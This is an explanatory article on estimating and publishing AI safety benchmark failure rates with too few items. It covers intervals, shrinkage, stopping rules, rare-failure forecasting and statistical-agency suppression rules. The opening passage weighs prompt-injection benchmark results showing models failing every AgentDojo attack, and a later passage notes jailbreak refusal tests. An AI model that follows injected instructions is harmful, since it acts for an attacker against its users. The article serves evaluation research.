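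Only the two prompt-injection benchmarks cover the same risk. Three models failed every AgentDojo attack and none of the 50 on InjecAgent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues interpret the AgentDojo failures as a real vulnerability because they were consistent across workspaces. But a peculiarity in AgentDojo's attacks or scoring would also produce consistent failures, so someone should examine the responses before concluding that these models are vulnerable to prompt injection in general.

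### Where to spend further items

Few evaluators can afford 50 new items in every subdomain. Jerzy Neyman's rule from 1934 divides a fixed number of items to minimize the total error variance. If an error in subdomain *i* has weight *w*_i, its weighted variance is *w*_i²*p*_i(1 − *p*_i)/*n*_i, and one more item reduces that by about *w*_i²*p*_i(1 − *p*_i)/*n*_i². The total is lowest when an extra item would help equally everywhere, so

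*n*_i should be proportional to *w*_i × √(*p*_i(1 − *p*_i)).

This formula should use shrunk rates because a raw rate of 0% would give a subdomain no new items. With equal weights and 600 new items in the twelve-subdomain example, the three subdomains with no failures would get about 44 items each and the worst would get about 58. Variance alone is therefore a weak reason to concentrate new items on the worst subdomain.

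Severity changes the allocation more. Suppose one of the subdomains without failures concerns biological weapons, and the evaluator considers a one-point error there as bad as a five-point error elsewhere. That subdomain would then get about 170 of the 600 items, and the others between 34 and 45 each.

A third approach is to run more tests where the result could still change a decision. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which prompt to run again. The method keeps a Beta posterior for each prompt's pass rate and updates it after every response. Let γ be the probability that a prompt's pass rate is below a chosen threshold. The method measures uncertainty about how many prompts clear the threshold by summing γ(1 − γ) over all prompts, then runs the prompt expected to reduce this sum most.

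On two agent benchmarks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than testing every prompt equally often. On JailbreakBench, with a threshold of 95% refusals, it saved no runs, because the model refused nearly every prompt almost every time and the method kept rechecking whether those prompts cleared the threshold. With a threshold of 80% or less, it needed 54% to 84% fewer runs.

Those savings are in repeated runs of fixed prompts, so they don't reduce the error from having few prompts. The same calculation could still help decide where to add new items if it were applied to subdomains instead of prompts. In the twelve-subdomain example, the probability of a true failure rate above 30% was about 14% after 4 failures and 7% after 3. With γ as that probability, γ(1 − γ) is 0.12 and 0.07, so the worst subdomain is probably the best place to start.

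### When to stop

Adding items until the result looks convincing can produce false alarms. If there is no real difference, someone who runs a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result still has about a 14% chance of finding one. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so its interpretation is the same whatever the reason for stopping.

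*Knowing When to Stop* presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that relies on this property. The software stops testing an item or a group of items once the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, and it can stop earlier if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten runs of each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The reduction was 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores, and the average score changed by only 0.6 percentage points.

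Much less can be saved when a subdomain has ten items. At a true failure rate of 15%, a 97% interval with the paper's width of 5 points would take about 960 independent items. A width of 20 points would take about 60, which is a more realistic target for a subdomain.

The method also requires items to be in random order, since a test that begins with the easy ones could stop too soon. Its intervals can be too narrow. In one simulation, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

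Another risk is stopping before a rare event has occurred. When the estimated score is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which delays stopping. It doesn't do this for scores near 100%, so a safety evaluator should score failures as 1 and safe responses as 0. With the opposite coding, rare failures would produce a score near 100%, and the software wouldn't delay stopping.

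### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are too rare for any of these retests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the misbehavior's rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Supporting an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs with no cases.

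Reichherzer and colleagues instead measure a failure in altered versions of the model where it is common, then extrapolate back to the original. With about 1,000 labelled runs per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, some of which were about 1 in 10,000 or lower. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. The method needs detailed access to two versions of a model, and they tested it only on short coding tasks with one model, Qwen3-8B. It also estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, so it doesn't measure failures on prompts missing from the test set.

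Other methods extrapolate across prompts. If *F* is the share of queries whose risk of a harmful response is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds that level is 1 − *F*^*n*. If one query in 10,000 exceeds it, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query, while 10,000 queries from real users have a 63% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the extreme risks from the highest ones found in testing, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The method assumes that a suitably transformed risk score for the worst query rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

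*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. The researchers used a random 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. Almost every request would have paraphrases in both parts, so the experiment tests forecasts for new wordings better than forecasts for new requests. Ten prompts are far too few for such a forecast, because it would depend almost entirely on the one or two riskiest. An evaluator who suspects a rare but severe failure in a subdomain has to write many more prompts for that subdomain.

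## What to publish for each subdomain

An auditor checking the evaluator's arithmetic needs the raw count and an interval that doesn't depend on other subdomains. A developer planning work across many subdomains wants the best guess for each one, which is the adjusted rate from a shrinkage or multilevel model. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the probability that the true failure rate exceeds a limit set in advance. A buyer comparing subdomains or models needs a rank interval.

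### One complete row

This is the row for fraud, the worst subdomain in the twelve-subdomain example:

| Subdomain | Failures | Raw rate (95% Wilson interval) | Adjusted rate (95% interval) | Chance that the true rate exceeds 30% | Rank interval (12 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 of 10 | 40% (17% to 69%) | 22% (11% to 45%) | 17% | 1 to 12 |

The adjusted figures come from the full Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model described earlier. Fixing the standard deviation of the true rates at its estimate of 7 points would lower the 17% to 14%. A uniform prior, which ignores the other eleven subdomains, would raise the 17% to 79%.

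The probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the prior is published with it. Different priors may still lead to the same decision. If missing a dangerous subdomain is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator flags any subdomain with a probability above 10%, and fraud exceeds that under all three priors. If the two errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%, and fraud would be flagged only under the uniform prior.

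A note under the table should give the effective number of items, the number of runs per item and the judge's error rates. Yu and colleagues also recommend recording the exact model version, the access date, the sampling settings, the system prompt and the judge's version. They would call the 40% an "observed rate" and keep "probability" for calibrated estimates.

### Thresholds at statistical agencies

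Official statisticians often have to decide whether a number is too unreliable to print. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a rule for percentages, which Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) set out in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. NCHS suppresses a percentage in any of these cases:

- The sample, or the effective sample after allowing for clustering, is below 30.
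- The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is at least 30 points wide.
- The interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, and its width is more than 130% of the estimate.

If there are no events and the interval is at most 5 percentage points wide, an official reviews the result before publication. A subdomain with no failures would need at least 72 independent items for its interval to be that narrow.

Other agencies use the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. Statistics Canada's *Quality level guidelines*, now archived, rate an estimate as acceptable if its relative standard error is at most 16.5%, marginal if it is above that but no more than 33.3%, and unacceptable if it is higher or the sample is below 30. The agency recommends against releasing unacceptable estimates, but provides a warning for users who release them anyway. In its *Technical Note Data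 Quality*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics puts one asterisk on estimates with a relative standard error above 25% and two on those above 50%, which the agency considers too unreliable for general use.

The table applies these rules to some possible safety results, assuming independent items:

| Failures | NCHS | Statistics Canada | Australian Bureau of Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Suppress | Unacceptable | Too unreliable for general use |
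| 4 of 10 | Suppress | Unacceptable | Use with caution |
| 20 of 50 | Publish | Marginal | Reliable |
| 9 of 60 | Publish | Marginal | Use with caution |
| 5 of 100 | Suppress | Unacceptable | Use with caution |
| 0 of 100 | Official review | No relative error to test | No relative error to test |
| 18 of 120 | Publish | Marginal | Reliable |

NCHS would suppress all twelve subdomains in the example, and the overall result of 18 in 120 would be rated only marginal under Canada's guidelines. NCHS would also suppress all 314 of AIR-Bench's narrowest categories, because each has only 15 to 30 prompts and the rewordings bring the effective number below 30 even in the largest. At a raw rate of 15%, a category would need about 60 independent items to meet the NCHS standard, or about 144 prompts if they were as closely related as assumed earlier for AIR-Bench.

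Clustering matters just as much in health surveys. In one example from Parker and colleagues, a sample of 447 Black children has an effective size of about 145. An estimated 2.0% had elevated blood pressure, with an interval from 0.3% to 6.4%. NCHS would suppress this estimate because the interval is about three times as wide as the estimate itself.

### Why relative error suits safety badly

For a raw rate p̂ based on *x* failures, the relative standard error is √((1 − p̂)/*x*). When failures are rare, this error depends almost entirely on *x*, so meeting a limit of 33.3% takes about nine failures, however many items the evaluator tested.

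A very safe model may never reach nine failures. With 5 failures out of 100, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, which is useful evidence that the true rate is fairly low. NCHS would still suppress the 5% estimate, because the interval's width is 193% of the estimate. At the same failure rate, the estimate would need a little over 200 items to pass.

The earlier NCHS rule for births and deaths was even stricter on rare events, suppressing rates based on fewer than 20 events (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*). A subdomain with a 1% failure rate would need about 2,000 items to produce 20 failures.

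The result also depends on whether the evaluator reports failures or passes. The same 100 items give a pass rate of 95% with an equally wide interval, but that width is only about 10% of the estimate. NCHS would publish the 95% with a footnote that the complementary 5% failure rate may be unreliable. A company could follow the rule and print "95% safe" while leaving out "5% unsafe". Safety evaluators would do better to limit the interval's width in percentage points, or the upper end of the interval for the failure rate.

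### Merging categories

The U.S. Census Bureau instead judged whole tables for its American Community Survey. Under the rule it introduced with the 2005 data, a table failed if more than half its estimates were not significantly different from zero at 90% confidence. The bureau could then publish a simpler table with some lines combined. Its *Data Release Rules* have since changed, with updates for 2025. In the twelve-subdomain example, only the three subdomains with 3 or 4 failures differ significantly from zero by the usual normal formula, so the table would fail the 2005 rule.

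The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Confidentiality and relative standard error* suggests combining categories or using a less detailed level of a hierarchy when small cells are unreliable. AIR-Bench has such a hierarchy, and its third tier averages 127 prompts per category.

A merged score, however, measures something broader and can hide the weakness that the narrow category was meant to detect. If the evaluator merges fraud with two subdomains that had no failures, the result is 4 out of 30, or 13%, which is below the model's overall rate. NCHS would still suppress this estimate because the interval's width is twice the estimate. A merged score is useful as an addition to the narrow counts, which remain available below it.

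### Should a safety benchmark leave cells blank?

The best argument for suppressing an estimate and leaving its cell blank is that readers ignore warnings. If the table includes the 40% for fraud, someone will quote it without its interval, and the company may then spend months fixing an apparent weakness that was mostly due to chance.

But leaving a cell blank can hide a severe harm. If the four failures were detailed answers about biological weapons, they would matter however wide the interval was, because the model really gave those answers. A minimum of 30 prompts would also give developers a reason to test their weakest categories with only 29, so that those results would not be published.

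NCHS automatically suppresses unreliable estimates partly because many of its reports have no room for intervals. Safety evaluators can publish a data file of any length, so lack of space rarely stops them from including intervals. NCHS also makes exceptions in reports that examine estimates one by one. Analysts can argue that an unreliable estimate is important and that readers can interpret it properly, and the report then includes it with a footnote.

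A reasonable policy is to leave unreliable adjusted rates out of headline charts but always publish the counts. In place of a bar, the chart can show the label "too few items to estimate (4 failures in 10)". If a subdomain with this label covers a severe harm, evaluators should also retest the model with new items.

The warning should be in words, because a symbol can mean different things in different reports. An asterisk means "use with caution" in the Australian tables, but in *Health, United States* it replaces a number that the agency has suppressed, according to CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates*.

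### What benchmarks publish now

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Practical efforts to address it mostly concern the judge, such as measuring how well raters agree, and only some benchmarks report confidence intervals.

They then audited AIR-Bench against a checklist of 37 recommendations. The benchmark fully met 7, partly met 15 and missed 15. On uncertainty, it got credit for reporting agreement between its judge and people, and partial credit for testing robustness. It gave no confidence intervals or standard errors, including for the best model's 89% refusal rate, and no safety margin for applying the results to real use.

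Yu and colleagues reprint each category's refusal rates for 20 models from the benchmark and its public leaderboard. They give the rates to three decimal places but omit item counts and intervals. Readers can sometimes work out a missing count from the scores. For example, all 20 self-harm scores are multiples of 1/90, so that category almost certainly has 90 prompts.

Claude 3 Sonnet refused all 90 prompts, but its score of 1.000 doesn't show which failure rates this result rules out. With 95% confidence, it would rule out rates above 3.3% if the prompts were independent, but it rules out only rates above 7.7% if they are as closely related as assumed earlier.

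Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. Their adjusted self-harm rate for this model is 0.00000, although the upper limit of 7.7%, adjusted the same way, would allow about one failure in 26,000 queries of all kinds. Adjusting for real use is a good idea, but the interval has to be adjusted along with the estimate.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks more broadly at how benchmarks can mislead decision-makers. It lists 57 failure modes and 196 precautions from 26 benchmarks. Experts give each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting this cuts the likelihood by 70%, which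 earns 0.56 points.

The resulting scores, called BenchRisk, run from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | AIR-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity (lasting usefulness) | 4 | 75 |
| Correctness | 33 | 77 |
| Comprehensiveness | 43 | 51 |
| Consistency | 43 | 81 |
| Intelligibility | 45 | 86 |
| Average | 34 | 74 |

Presenting scores without their uncertainty is one of the failure modes. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. The results from McGregor and colleagues are more encouraging, since many of their 26 benchmarks earned points for addressing this problem. But the 26 weren't a random sample, because McGregor and colleagues took them from an existing list and added some that interested them professionally.

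Only AILuminate earned points for studying what potential users need from its displays. Such studies would be especially useful for tables like the one for fraud, since many readers will not know why it shows both a raw rate of 40% and an adjusted rate of 22%.

The BenchRisk scores are rough. Five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark and agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.53). AILuminate also shares at least one author with BenchRisk. The 40-point gap between the two averages is probably too large for these problems to explain, but smaller gaps deserve little weight.

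### Official guidance

NIST's report on statistical models, AI 800-3, is the most relevant official advice. Keller and colleagues tested multilevel logistic models on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. When the statistical model fitted well, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

NIST recommends that evaluators say which kind of accuracy they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, but it doesn't prescribe a formula. For a safety subdomain, following this advice means stating whether the interval describes the failure rate on only the ten prompts or on all similar prompts.

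The report also shows why an evaluator might publish more than a rate and an interval. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the data table task, they answered each question more consistently from run to run, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A safety evaluator who finds the same pattern should write more questions instead of repeating the old ones.

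A second document, AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running automated benchmarks. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and it includes a section on analyzing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

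Nine countries and the European Union have built on that draft through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI testing bodies. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to consider whether a benchmark has enough items for the comparison they want to make. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, refusal tests or tests of how models tend to behave, so it gives little help with publishing safety failure rates by subdomain.

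### Who should choose the model and the prior?

NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. This works well when the evaluator has no stake in the result, but developers often test their own models. The methods described earlier can adjust the same failure rate, 4 out of 10, to 14%, 22% or 32%, and each method is defensible. A developer who chooses a method after seeing the results could pick the one that gives the lowest rate.

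The benchmark's maintainer is usually a better choice to set the prior, because a maintainer can fit it to earlier models, publish it before testing a new one and use it for everyone. The limit for an acceptable failure rate depends on how bad the harm is, so the regulator or the people responsible for the release should set it, also in advance. Current benchmarks offer them little help, since only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

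An NCHS analyst who wants to publish an unreliable estimate has to justify it to a clearance official, and the two decide together whether to publish it. A developer who thinks the standard prior is wrong for its model could likewise publish a result based on a different prior, alongside the maintainer's result and the reason for the change.

### Why raw counts belong beside adjusted figures

An adjusted rate depends on results from outside the subdomain. Suppose a second model also fails 4 of 10 fraud prompts, but its overall failure rate is 5%. With the same prior strength, its adjusted rate for fraud is 15%, compared with 22% for the first model. A buyer who saw only the adjusted rates would think the second model did better on fraud.

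Adjusted rates are also hard to reuse. A researcher who mistakes the 22% for a raw rate and shrinks it again will get 17%. With the counts, the researcher can combine several tests correctly, try another prior or correct for judge errors.

Adjusting for real use can change the figures even more. Yu and colleagues estimated the harm from poor responses to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These harm estimates are useful for deciding where to act first, but not for judging which model responds better.

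Publishing the inputs also lets readers catch mistakes. In their main table of adjusted rates for Claude 3 Haiku, Yu and colleagues give violence and extremism a rate of about 1.15% of all queries. This can't be right, because such requests make up only 0.79% of queries. The full figures in their appendix show that they swapped the results for violence and sexual content in the main table.

Some benchmarks keep their prompts private so that developers can't train on them, a practice McGregor and colleagues give credit for. Maintainers can still publish counts, along with each item's label, an anonymous item number and a code for the idea it came from, without releasing its text. Outsiders could then recalculate every interval in the table, including the correction for related prompts.
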